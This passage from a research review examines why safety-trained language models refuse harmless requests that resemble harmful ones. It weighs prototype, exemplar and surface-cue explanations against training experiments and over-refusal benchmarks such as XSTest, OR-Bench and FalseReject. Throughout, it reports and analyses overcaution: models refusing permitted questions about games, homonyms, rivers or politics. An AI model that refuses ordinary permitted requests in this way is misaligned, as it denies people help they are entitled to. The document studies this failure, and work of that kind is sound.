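Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, describe a similar pattern in the reinforcement learning of safety. For about the first 40 training steps, refusals seemed to depend on the formatting around the request. Over-refusal then kept rising until about step 100, although the rewards were already near their maximum. They attribute this rise to sensitive words. After that, the rewards levelled off and the updates to the model became much weaker, even though it was still refusing harmless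 requests. The three phases are an interpretation of several training curves, but they fit the worked example, where a rule based on wording would leave no errors from which to learn about harm. Liu and colleagues reduced over-refusal by more than 58% with a method that included harmless requests containing the same sensitive words.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that guard models also rely on shortcuts. A surface shortcut is widespread among guards that label answers, and smaller models are generally more vulnerable to it. Suppressing a few internal components made the resulting errors much rarer while mostly preserving the guards' ability to recognize harm, so a model can apparently rely on a shortcut even when it has learned a better way to detect harm.

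Shortcut learning and prototypes can overlap, since a prototype can consist mostly of wording. The two accounts differ when several features separate the training cases equally well. The prototype rule uses all of them, weighted by the gap between the centres, as with the 16 and the 12 above, while a pure shortcut might use only wording. In that case, making a request more harmful without changing its wording would leave refusal unchanged, whereas under the prototype rule refusal would rise steadily.

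### When trained networks do settle on centres

Some evidence suggests that networks develop centres without anyone designing them. Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets, and kept training them long after they had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images. In the last layer, the representations of images from the same class moved closer to their average. On new images, the networks' choices increasingly matched the rule of picking the class with the nearest centre. Papyan and colleagues call this pattern neural collapse. They also proved that, once each class has shrunk to a point and the points are evenly spaced, two standard kinds of linear classifier must make the same decisions as the nearest-centre rule. The equivalence in the worked example can therefore hold in more than two dimensions.

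Full collapse, where every harmful training request ends up at the same point in a layer, would support the claim that harm has a centre. But it would undermine the typicality gradient, because no harmful training request would be more typical than another in that layer. A gradient would have to come from new requests that don't reach that point, or from earlier layers where the requests are still spread out.

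The theory also fits language models poorly. Neural collapse normally needs a limited number of classes, equal numbers of examples in each, consistent labels, and training well past zero errors. Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that next-token prediction meets none of these conditions. For example, the same few words can have many continuations, so the labels conflict. They trained many small models on simple children's stories and treated each of 29,233 possible next tokens as a class. With larger models and longer training, the models' choices came closer to the nearest-centre rule, but the class averages didn't line up with the classifier's weights as they do in full collapse.

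Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped tokens into ten broad categories and measured the sources of variation in the hidden states of 14 existing language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Differences between categories accounted for only 4% to 12% of the variation in 13 of the models, while differences between contexts of the same token accounted for 79% to 91%. Abrahao argues that the model needs this contextual variation to store information about context, so further training wouldn't remove it, although researchers often regard it as incomplete collapse.

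None of these categories is harm, so the results are only indirect evidence. Refusal training has only a few broad outcomes, so it avoids the problem of too many classes, but it still tends to have unequal groups, disputed labels and a short training run. The closest test is in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), which trained BERT, an older language model, to classify online comments as toxic or not. It found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual length of training. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) also notes that standard training doesn't enforce collapse. A language model may have a centre for harm, but the image results are not a good reason to assume that it does.

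### Tests that could separate the accounts

To test whether learners compare new items with a prototype (the centre of a category) or with the exemplars they have seen, psychologists have left the centre out of training and then tested it. A new item can match a stored centre exactly, but it can't be close to all the scattered exemplars at once. The typicality curve should therefore keep rising towards the centre if learners use a prototype, and flatten near it if they use exemplars. *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* reports this contrast for dot patterns. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, describe experiments in which macaques learned families of shapes and almost always accepted the centre. The prototype model fitted their choices closely, while the exemplar model was often off by about 10%.

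This test is less decisive than it sounds because its outcome depends on how researchers measure distance. Under other assumptions, exemplar models have done about as well on this kind of data. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* also argues that exemplars alone can produce patterns that look like prototypes.

For a language model, a researcher could choose one harmful request as the centre, write variants that change it in different ways, train the model to refuse the variants without including the original, and then test it on the original. The researcher would need to choose the answered cases as carefully as the refused ones. In the balanced version of the worked example, no training case lies at the refused centre of (0.5, 0.8), yet both formulas give a request there a refusal probability of 0.97, because the flattening affects the similarity to both groups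 and cancels out.

Comparing distance to the centre with distance to the nearest training case is more promising. Suppose nine refused cases sit at (0.9, 0.8), one quiet refused case sits at (0.1, 0.8), and ten answered cases sit at (0.1, 0.2). The quiet case moves the refused centre only slightly, from (0.9, 0.8) to (0.82, 0.8). If a new request is almost identical to the quiet case, the prototype formula gives a refusal probability of 0.17. The exemplar formula gives 0.79, because one very close case outweighs the nine distant ones.

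*Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* describes a simpler version, which compares practised and new items at the same distance from the centre. If people do better on the practised items, they must have stored something about individual cases. The same test on a model would compare requests from its safety training with new requests equally close to the centre. Xue and colleagues have part of the necessary evidence. They measured how close harmless requests were, in their fine-tuned model's hidden states, to the nearest 5 to 20 harmless remainders of refused training requests. The requests the model refused were closer than the ones it answered. But they didn't check whether distance to the centre would have predicted the refusals equally well.

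Exceptions are another way to test for prototype learning. Smith and colleagues describe a task in which some shapes belonged to one family but looked like the other. One macaque kept putting them in the wrong family over 60,000 trials, although there were only four. People and pigeons made the same mistake early in a similar task but eventually learned the exceptions. A researcher could put a few misleading cases into a safety training set and test the model at intervals. If the model got them wrong for a long time while sorting the rest correctly, its early behaviour would look more like prototype learning, even if it learned the exceptions later.

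Researchers can also fit both formulas to a model's refusals and see which leaves the smaller error. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) did this with the choices of people and of learning models in a categorization task. With real language, the difference may be small. Battleday and colleagues compared the formulas on more than 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 images and found that prototype models did about as well as exemplar models. In their simulations, exemplar models did clearly better on complex categories when there were few features, but not when there were many. They add that some of the image features came from networks built to separate classes with straight boundaries, which may have favoured prototypes. The same caution applies to hidden states. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language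 prediction* (2025) used language-model representations to sort everyday objects into categories. The prototype rule got about 92% right and the exemplar rule about 89%. Because researchers chose the rules, this comparison doesn't show which one a model uses.

A good fit for the exemplar formula would also need careful interpretation. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) argues that any network trained in the standard way is approximately a weighted sum of similarities to its training examples. The similarity between two items depends on how the network responded to both during training, not on a fixed distance. If the argument is right, even a network that behaves exactly like a prototype model can also be described by an exemplar formula. It is therefore more useful to test whether a single average predicts the network's refusals as well as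 the full set of cases does.

Researchers should also allow for harm having several centres. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that wrongly refused requests lie within the clusters of their own tasks, such as translation or summarizing, and share no common direction. Measuring distance to a single average for all harm could therefore miss a prototype effect within each task.

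To separate prototypes from surface cues and written rules, a test needs requests that people rate as equally harmful and equally explicit but that differ in how typical the kind of harm is. If the model relies on prototypes, it should refuse less often as the harm becomes less typical. Its refusal rate should stay level if it relies on surface cues, because the wording is equally alarming throughout, or if it follows a rule that clearly covers all the cases. If it recognizes harm but doesn't use that knowledge, refusals could fall while measures of its harm recognition stay high.

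### What else changes with typicality

Severity is the hardest factor to control for. The harms that come to mind first are often serious, and a developer may reasonably want more caution where a mistake would do more harm. A model with no prototype would then refuse severe requests more readily than mild ones. If the severe requests also happened to be typical, the result would look like a typicality gradient.

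Frequency is a related problem because typical cases are usually common, so a model gets more practice with them. A researcher would need to count similar examples in the safety data and the pretraining data separately, since a subject can be common on the web but rare among refused requests. This is possible only for models with open training data. *LECAT* (2026) notes that little is known about how language models acquire categories from pretraining data. It examines separately whether a model has memorized a category's members, can apply the category to new ones, and can adjust to the context, a distinction that matters here because a typicality gradient could reflect memorization alone.

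A model may also answer an unusual harmful request because it fails to identify the request's purpose. Obscure subjects and indirect phrasing make this more likely, and they also tend to make a request less typical. Asking the model to explain the request's likely purpose in a separate conversation can test for this. If it can't, the problem is comprehension, and better training on refusals might do little to fix it. Human typicality ratings have a similar weakness because, as Hampton found, they partly reflect unfamiliarity.

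Finally, the developer may have intended the reply. Policies differ on subjects such as drugs, weapons and security research, and many allow general information but forbid detailed instructions. If a benchmark labels a request as harmful but the developer's policy permits an answer, the reply reflects a disagreement about the boundary, not a failure to recognize an atypical case. The same applies to a refusal that the policy requires, even if most people consider the request harmless. If a developer has published its policy, researchers can relabel the requests under it and check whether the gradient remains.

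## Training experiments on how refusal spreads

Researchers who train refusals themselves can change the training examples and see which other requests the model starts to refuse.

### More of the same refusals

An early experiment, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), varied only the amount of safety data. The researchers added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe answers, most of them refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They trained two sizes of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, and a similar model, Falcon. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the replies much less harmful. With 2,000, the smaller LLaMA gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest.

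The added requests came from a collection of deliberate attempts to draw out harmful replies, and the team didn't balance them with harmless requests that looked similar. The data was lopsided, much like the data in the worked example, so the model would produce this result whether it had learned a prototype, stored exemplars or relied on wording as a shortcut.

In the same paper, the team also rewrote its safety data from questions into commands. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful commands more often than models trained on the commands, although the two sets covered the same harms. The grammatical form should have made little difference if the models had learned a category based purely on what was being asked for, so the models trained on questions had apparently tied refusal partly to form.

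Bianchi and colleagues also found that the model trained without safety data gave safe answers when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but would write in support of the same claim when instructed to. Some relevant learning had therefore happened before the model was trained to refuse, but it didn't carry over to following instructions. This is some evidence against the claim that safety training creates the category of harm.

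### Taking the harm out of a request

Xue and colleagues measured how far refusal spreads beyond the training requests. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents "legally and securely". If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the new request, they repeated the process.

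GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless remainder in three ways. In the first, it kept every object and action but changed the wording. In the second, it could omit one element, and in the third, any number, so the filing cabinet request became a general one about safely obtaining documents from an office. The table gives the share of these requests that an "uncensored" copy of Llama 3 refused before and after supervised fine-tuning. The mixed training gave refusals of harmful requests a weight of 20% and answers to harmless ones a weight of 80%.

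| Harmless request | Before training | After training on refusals only | After mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of the harmful request | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any elements may be missing | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The training caused the over-refusal, since the same model had refused almost none of these requests beforehand. Afterward, it refused even the loosest versions, which share little with the original except a general subject, almost half the time.

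Rewording alone hardly changed the refusal rate, but this doesn't rule out that the model was reacting to a simple list of alarming words. The published example of a reworded request still mentions the office, the filing cabinet and the documents, and mainly replaces "explain the steps" with "describe the procedure", so a model that had linked refusal to those nouns would also keep refusing. The word "legally" is more informative. It appears in the harmless version of that example but not in the harmful one, so if other remainders contain similar assurances, the model was refusing most of them despite an explicit statement that the purpose was lawful.

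A second model, the chat version of Llama 2, showed a similar decline, from 67% to 32%, under a variant of the training. Meta had already safety-trained this model, and before the experiment it refused 22% of the remainders but only 3% of the loosest versions. Ordinary commercial safety training may have left a similar gradient, although the model may not have seen these particular requests.

These results don't show whether the models compare requests with the average harmful example, because each rewriting moves a request away from the harmful example it came from and probably from the average too. A better comparison would use remainders of unusual harmful requests, which are close to one training case but far from the average. If the models refused those as often as remainders of typical requests, that would support the exemplar account. Xue and colleagues have the material for this comparison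 but report only overall rates.

Their finding that refused requests lie closer to the remainders in hidden states has another weakness besides the lack of a comparison with a centre. The test requests came from a dialogue collection called Koala, and the hidden states came from the last token of each request, when the model may already be preparing its reply. Two requests could have similar states just because the model is about to refuse both, so the similarity might be a result of refusal rather than its cause. Measuring the same distances before the training would help settle this.

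### Repairing the damage with matched examples

If refusal spreads to the harmless parts of a request, training the model to answer those parts should limit the spread. Xue and colleagues tested this with 248 harmless remainders and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general training set. These are the results for the uncensored Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning:

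| Test | Before training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: ordinary dialogue (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused: harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Refused: difficult lookalikes (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused: database tasks (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
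| Answered: harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Answered: harmful half of JailbreakBench | 80.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Answered: harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but somewhat increased harmful compliance. The increase was larger with reinforcement learning, where harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench was 25.3% for matched examples and 8.2% for ordinary ones.

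The paper overstates the repair when it says that the method brings refusals "below the baseline level". Every refusal rate in this table is higher than before training, and the trained model still refused more than half of the difficult lookalikes. The overall averages are also unreliable. The paper gives the untrained Llama 3 an average of 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another, although its scores on every test are the same in both. The higher figure is the sum of the two component averages, but the paper defines the overall average as their mean.

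It is also odd that a model refused 96% of school mathematics problems after training on 22,000 ordinary answers. Bianchi and colleagues used a similar number of ordinary examples from the same source and saw no general loss of ability. Something else in the set-up, perhaps the weighting of the two kinds of data, probably made the ordinary examples look worse than they usually are. The reinforcement learning results are more plausible. In those experiments, the model trained on ordinary examples refused no mathematics problems, but it refused 98.5% of the difficult lookalikes, compared with 57.1% after training on matched examples. Matched examples therefore seem to help with lookalikes, even if they don't help with mathematics.

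The most useful result comes from a smaller test, where the team replaced the matched examples with their looser rewritings. Koala refusals rose from 21% to 55% when one element could be missing, and to 60% when any element could be. Harmful compliance fell from 8% to about 4%. The repair apparently depended on a very close match.

Local similarity doesn't explain why the Koala requests benefited, because they are everyday requests that don't closely resemble the remainders. The result therefore isn't clear evidence for exemplars, even though only near neighbours helped. The balanced version of the worked example offers a better explanation. When a harmful request and its harmless counterpart differ in almost nothing except the harm, the model has to use the harm to tell them apart. If other details differ too, it can use those, and what it learns may carry over badly to new requests. This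 would be true whether or not the model had a centre for harm. The evidence is also a single comparison on one model.

### Teaching a model not to discuss rivers

Harmful requests are hard to use in these experiments because models have already learned something about harm. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2025) avoids this problem by making models refuse questions about harmless subjects. Its benchmark, SELECT, contains 394 concepts from a database that records which concepts belong to which broader ones. A model made to refuse questions about rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile, but should still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general.

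They tried five methods on up to six models. Zero-shot prompting tells the model to avoid the concept, and few-shot prompting adds six worked examples. Activation steering alters the model's hidden states to cause a refusal whenever a question seems related to the concept. The other two methods change the model's parameters. One uses supervised fine-tuning alone, and the other adds direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer one reply over another. The methods produced different results on Llama 3.1 8B.

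| Method | Refuses questions on the concept | Refuses questions on its subtypes | Answers questions on parent and sibling concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 97.4% | 72.6% | 78.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | 97.0% | 83.8% | 68.6% |
| Activation steering | 97.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.2% | 76.3% | 69.6% |
| Fine-tuning with preference optimization | 70.2% | 67.4% | 75.5% |

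In most cases the models refused more than 80% of questions about the concept itself. Refusal was 19% lower on average for subtypes. The drop was 21% to 26% with prompting and steering, but only 7% with supervised fine-tuning. With Llama 3.1, refusal under prompting and steering fell further as subtypes became more distant from the concept, while refusal with fine-tuning held steady or rose.

Vasisht and colleagues measured how many steps separate a subtype from the concept in the database, not how typical the subtype is, so they didn't establish a typicality gradient, though the result looks like one. The Nile, for example, is a very specific river but also a very typical one. They also counted how often the concepts appear in a large pretraining corpus, and found mostly weak to moderate correlations with the results. Frequency isn't typicality either, as the rugs and tables in the psychology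 textbook show. Someone could test typicality directly with categories that people have already rated, by training a model to refuse questions about fruit and then asking it about apples and olives.

The advantage of fine-tuning is also less impressive than it looks, because half of the questions used to teach refusal with this method were about subtypes. Few-shot prompting and steering also included some subtype questions. Only zero-shot prompting included none, so it is the only method that tests whether a refusal extends to subtypes without examples of them.

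Vasisht and colleagues asked each model whether every subtype belonged to its parent concept, and found that wrong answers could account for only about 35% of the missed refusals. In the other cases, the model would, say, correctly identify the Nile as a river but still answer a question about it. This resembles the account in which a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. A more charitable explanation is that the instruction was ambiguous. The prompt told the model to refuse questions "specifically about" the concept, and a question about one novelist isn't obviously a question about people.

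SELECT also shows that over-refusal doesn't depend on harm. Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 refused about 30% of questions about parent and sibling concepts, none of which it was supposed to refuse. Over-refusal was worse for combined subjects, such as books about people. After supervised fine-tuning on these subjects, models answered fewer than half of the neighbouring questions. They also refused subtypes more often than the concept itself, 95% against 86% in one case. If the concept were the centre of what the models had learned to refuse, they should refuse it more often than its subtypes, though the subtype questions in the training data may explain the difference.

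Steering can spread refusal even more widely. *Refusal Steering* (2025) tried to make a model refuse every political question, but the model also refused most of a random set of general requests.

### The same requests with different replies

Kim and Kim changed how a model refuses, whereas the experiments above changed what it refuses. They fine-tuned four base models on stock refusals, reasons or both. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the harmless XSTest questions after training on both, 48% after training on stock refusals alone, and 71% after training on reasons alone. The last figure rose to 80% when the reasons named the specific act and what was wrong with it. The corresponding figures for a Mistral model were 49%, 56%, 75% and 83%.

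Training on reasons alone raised harmful compliance on one test, MaliciousInstruct, from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. On a set of tests that use disguised or adversarial requests, harmful compliance was about the same as with full refusals.

These results are hard to explain if over-refusal depends only on the refused requests. The requests were the same in every condition, and so was their average, at least before training. Yet Llama refused or only partly answered between 20% and 61% of harmless questions, depending on the condition. The reply evidently affects which features of a request the model learns to use. The model can learn to give a stock phrase from anything the requests have in common, but to give a specific reason it has to consider what the particular request is about. *Think Before Refusal* reached a similar result earlier by training models to reflect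 on safety before they reply, which reduced over-refusal without making them less safe.

Repetition itself seems to contribute to the spread of refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, Llama answered only 44% of the XSTest questions, almost as few as with a stock refusal, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. With fifteen differently worded refusals, it answered 55%, still well below its rate with reasons alone.

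They also looked at which words in a question most influenced the start of Llama's reply. After training on full refusals, these were isolated risky words, such as a violent verb, in 61% of the XSTest questions they inspected. After training on reasons alone, this never happened, and in almost all of the questions the model relied on the parts that carried the meaning. This is some of the most direct evidence for the surface-cue account, although it depends on people's judgments of which words were meaningful.

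In another experiment, they added the stock refusal only to training requests that contained one chosen word: *drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* or *shoot*. The model then refused harmless questions containing that word more often. For example, it answered 72% of the questions with *shoot* when that was the chosen word, and 88% to 90% otherwise. The effect was smaller for *money*. The share of *money* questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when *money* was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when almost any other word was chosen. With 50 questions per word, the difference between 36% and 42% is three questions.

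Separate centres for separate topics could explain an effect tied to one word, because the word and the topic occur together in the training data. A single centre for all harm can't easily explain it. The researchers could have separated the effect of the word from that of the topic by testing harmless questions about firearms that avoid the word *shoot*.

### Separating lookalikes before training

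Lu and colleagues trained three newer models with a version of the method in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* and tracked their refusals during training. Refusals of harmful requests and of harmless requests that resemble them rose together. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary request, such as one to describe how a hurricane forms, temporarily reached about 10%.

They explain this with a formula for how one training step on a request x changes the model's reply to another request x′:

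change in log-probabilities for x′ ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the size of the step, G is the push that the training reply y gives to the model's output, and A converts the resulting change into log-probabilities. K measures how much the two requests depend on the same parameters in the same way. When K is large, teaching the model to refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′. Lu and colleagues applied the formula to the first token of the reply and estimated K for 25 requests of each kind. K was already high between harmful requests and lookalikes before safety training, which barely changed it. They conclude that the similarity comes from pretraining, which contradicts the origin claim in the prototype hypothesis.

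The theory fits a single central prototype as well as it fits many stored cases, although its formula looks like an exemplar model. K is the dot product of two gradients, each a list of how the output responds to each parameter. Adding up one gradient's dot products with a thousand others gives the same total as taking its dot product with their average and multiplying by a thousand. At any one step, the combined effect of a thousand refusals is therefore a thousand times the effect of their average gradient.

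Lu and colleagues then added a stage before ordinary safety training to reduce the similarity. Using 250 harmless questions from XSTest and 500 harmful requests, they trained the middle layers to push the two groups apart and draw the members of each group together. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless lookalikes that the three models answered rose from 72% to 83%, from 34% to 71%, and from 59% to 85%. Safety scores improved for the smallest model and fell by one or two points for the other two. XSTest results also improved, but those questions were in the training data. The two larger models gave somewhat weaker replies in general after the change.

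A comparison group received the same 250 harmless questions as ordinary training pairs with helpful answers. On OR-Bench, this helped one model and did nothing for the other two. Xue and colleagues succeeded with 248 examples, but theirs closely matched the refused training requests, whereas the 250 XSTest questions came from elsewhere and were mixed with 20,000 ordinary instructions.

The extra stage draws each group together, so it more or less builds two centres. Its success shows that a model organized this way can refuse more accurately. It doesn't show that ordinary safety training organizes models this way, and the results without the extra stage suggest that harmful requests and lookalikes normally overlap.

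*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) ranks training examples by their estimated influence on refusal and rewrites the replies in the most influential ones. Rewriting those replies as refusals made an OLMo 2 model safer on several tests, but the model also refused more of the harmless XSTest questions. Selecting the examples that matter most for refusing harmful requests does not seem to exclude those that cause over-refusal.

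### A boundary inside one topic

A developer may want a model to refuse some political requests and answer others. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda. They first trained it on about 40,000 requests, all of them harmful, and its refusal rate on new requests of this kind rose from 9% to 85%.

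The training data had concentrated on politics, but unsafe replies on three general tests of harmful requests also fell, from 26% to 0.1%. Refusal of XSTest's harmless questions, which resemble harmful ones, rose from 2% to 74%. The improvement on the general tests is weak evidence about what the model has learned, because a model that refuses three quarters of such harmless questions will do well on any test of harmful requests. A shared category of harm could also explain the improvement, since refusal learned for one kind of harm would then extend to the rest.

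Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, found a similar spread with much less over-refusal. They located a small set of parameters in each model that matter for refusal and edited only those, using harmful requests of one kind. When they did this for crime in Llama 3.1 8B, refusal on SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 topics, rose from 75% to 95%, while refusal of harmless requests in their own test rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. The parameters they identified for different kinds of harm also overlapped substantially. This is better evidence that the kinds of harm share something inside the model, but Meta had already safety-trained the model. The edit may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse, which needn't involve a common centre for harm.

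To make the political boundary more precise, López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of harmful training requests. In one test pair, the harmless request is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, while the harmful one is a demand for an argument that the agency's enforcement of the policy was malicious. On 1,539 new pairs, the model's refusal rate fell from 33% to 4% for harmless requests and from 92% to 88% for harmful ones. In a second model, it fell by 53 percentage points for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones.

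The pairs share a topic, so the model can't be separating them by topic alone. It could still be using the form of the request, because the harmless requests are for facts or explanations and the harmful ones are often for persuasion. The form is close to the rule here, since the policy forbids certain kinds of persuasion. Requests for harmless persuasion, such as a speech encouraging people to vote, would show whether the model had learned the rule or only the form.

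The replies mattered here too, as they did for Kim and Kim. The team also compared training the model on almost identical harmless requests with answers from an outside source or from the model itself. Over-refusal on XSTest was 15% with the outside answers and 5% with the model's own. The team had also checked that the model's own answers were not refusals, so the source of the answers may not fully explain the difference.

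Training on a separate set of nearly 12,000 harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words sharply reduced refusals on XSTest. The result is weaker than it seems because the team built the set from 18 types of request that include XSTest's own, such as homonyms, figures of speech and violent verbs with harmless targets. The paper also gives conflicting results for harmful compliance. According to the text, it fell compared with training on refusals alone, but according to a figure caption, it rose from near zero.

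When López-Ávila and colleagues added the harmless political counterparts to a model that had already seen general harmless data, XSTest refusals and general safety scores changed little. The correction stayed close to the political boundary. If the model compared every request with one centre for harm and one for harmless requests, thousands of new harmless examples should have moved the harmless centre and affected other topics. Several local centres or stored exemplars would fit this result better. However, the general data may have left too little over-refusal on XSTest for the new examples to reduce.

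## Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Everyday conversations contain too few wrongly refused requests to study, so researchers write harmless requests that look harmful and count how many a released model refuses. How they write and choose those requests limits what the counts can show about prototypes.

### Lookalikes written by hand

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand, and each of its ten kinds of harmless question resembles harmful ones in a different way. A question about where to buy a can of coke shares the word "coke" with a question about drugs. A question about how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty* describes a violent act, and only the setting makes it harmless. Other questions are about the definition of armed robbery, Saddam Hussein's reasons for invading Kuwait, and James Bond's social security number.

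In 2023, researchers tested three models and read every reply themselves. They ran two of the models with and without a safety-focused system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). A partial refusal mixes refusing with answering.

| Model | Harmless questions: full refusal | Harmless questions: partial refusal | Harmful questions: full refusal | Harmful questions: partial refusal |
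|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B without it | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B with system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B without it | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

These scores are out of date, but their pattern is still informative. With its system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 96% of the questions that put a harmful act in a harmless setting, but only 28% of those that used a word with a second, harmful meaning. Without the prompt, the figures were 60% and 8%. The prototype account predicts this order because killing someone in a game resembles a typical harm in almost every way except the setting. But the cue account predicts the same order, because "kill someone" is also a more alarming phrase than "coke".

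Röttger and colleagues favour the cue account. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared in Llama 2's safety data mostly in harmful requests, but they couldn't check because Meta hasn't published the data. Some replies don't fit a simple misreading of words. Llama 2 usually recognized that a question was about a game or a film and refused anyway. When a question contained a figure of speech, it often objected to the literal meaning and then answered the intended one. It had understood these questions, so the error was in the decision to refuse, which fits the account in which a model has knowledge it doesn't use. GPT-4 made a different kind of error. It fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details and very few others, as if it were applying a privacy rule too widely.

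Every XSTest question contains an alarming word or phrase, so the benchmark can't measure how much such words matter compared with harm itself. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports a preregistered comparison that varied real harm and alarming words separately. Harm weighed more than alarming words in the refusals of a 1.5-billion-parameter model (coefficients of 5.12 and 2.20). The coefficient for words is an upper bound because the two groups of harmless requests came from different datasets.

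### Lookalikes written by models

By 2024, newer models could answer nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions, and writing harder ones by hand was slow. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing in *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, generate requests that language models would reject, 2,000 for each of ten categories, including violence, privacy and deception. Mixtral then rewrote each request as five harmless ones that models might still refuse.

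Three other models (versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5) voted on whether each rewritten request was harmless. When they voted that it wasn't, a model without safety restrictions answered the request, which stayed in the dataset if the panel found the answer safe. This produced 80,000 harmless requests, and Cui and colleagues added about 600 harmful ones. They also made a harder subset of over 1,000 harmless requests that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

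On the hard subset, Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of requests and GPT-4o refused 7%. Refusal rates also varied widely between versions of the same model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 57% to 13% between its first and last tested versions. Among Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the rate fell from 96% for Llama 2 to 38% for Llama 3 and 3% for Llama 3.1.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *FalseReject* to find requests that would still be difficult for newer models. They extracted people, places, objects and ideas from existing harmful requests. One model wrote harmless requests around this material, a second judged whether each was unsafe, and the first used that feedback to make its requests look more dangerous while staying harmless. The researchers kept a request only if at least one model in a test pool refused it and a final check found it harmless. The dataset has 16,000 requests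 in 44 categories, and human annotators checked the 1,100 that form the test set.

Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of the requests, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 88%. Larger models did no better overall. A Llama model with one billion parameters answered 78%, and one with 405 billion answered 56%.

Many of the other replies gave safe, partial help. If these count as acceptable, the largest Llama's score rises from 56% to 75%, and Mistral 7B's from 82% to 99%. Zhang, Huang and colleagues built a medical benchmark, *Health-ORSC-Bench*, around such replies, because scoring replies only as refusals or answers gives no credit for safe, general guidance on a borderline question.

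Mistral 7B's high score may only mean that it rarely refuses anything, since an earlier version fully answered 64% of XSTest's harmful questions. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 biology research prompts, and adds 15 requests with no defensive or medical purpose to identify models that rarely refuse. According to the paper, a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of those 15.

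FalseReject also supplies training data, which improved a model more on FalseReject's own test than on another benchmark. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on ordinary data, with or without the FalseReject examples. Adding the examples raised the share of acceptable replies from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's test, but only from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench's hard subset. The training replies are written to describe both a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, and the scoring accepts replies of that kind.

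### Trading one error for the other

In Cui and colleagues' tests, models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. This suggests that greater safety comes with a fairly consistent increase in over-refusal.

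Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no such price in an audit of 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They report over-refusal rates on OR-Bench from 0.26% to 40.7%. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03, which is practically zero, whereas a strict trade-off would put it near −1. Four of the models show how widely the combinations varied:

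| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

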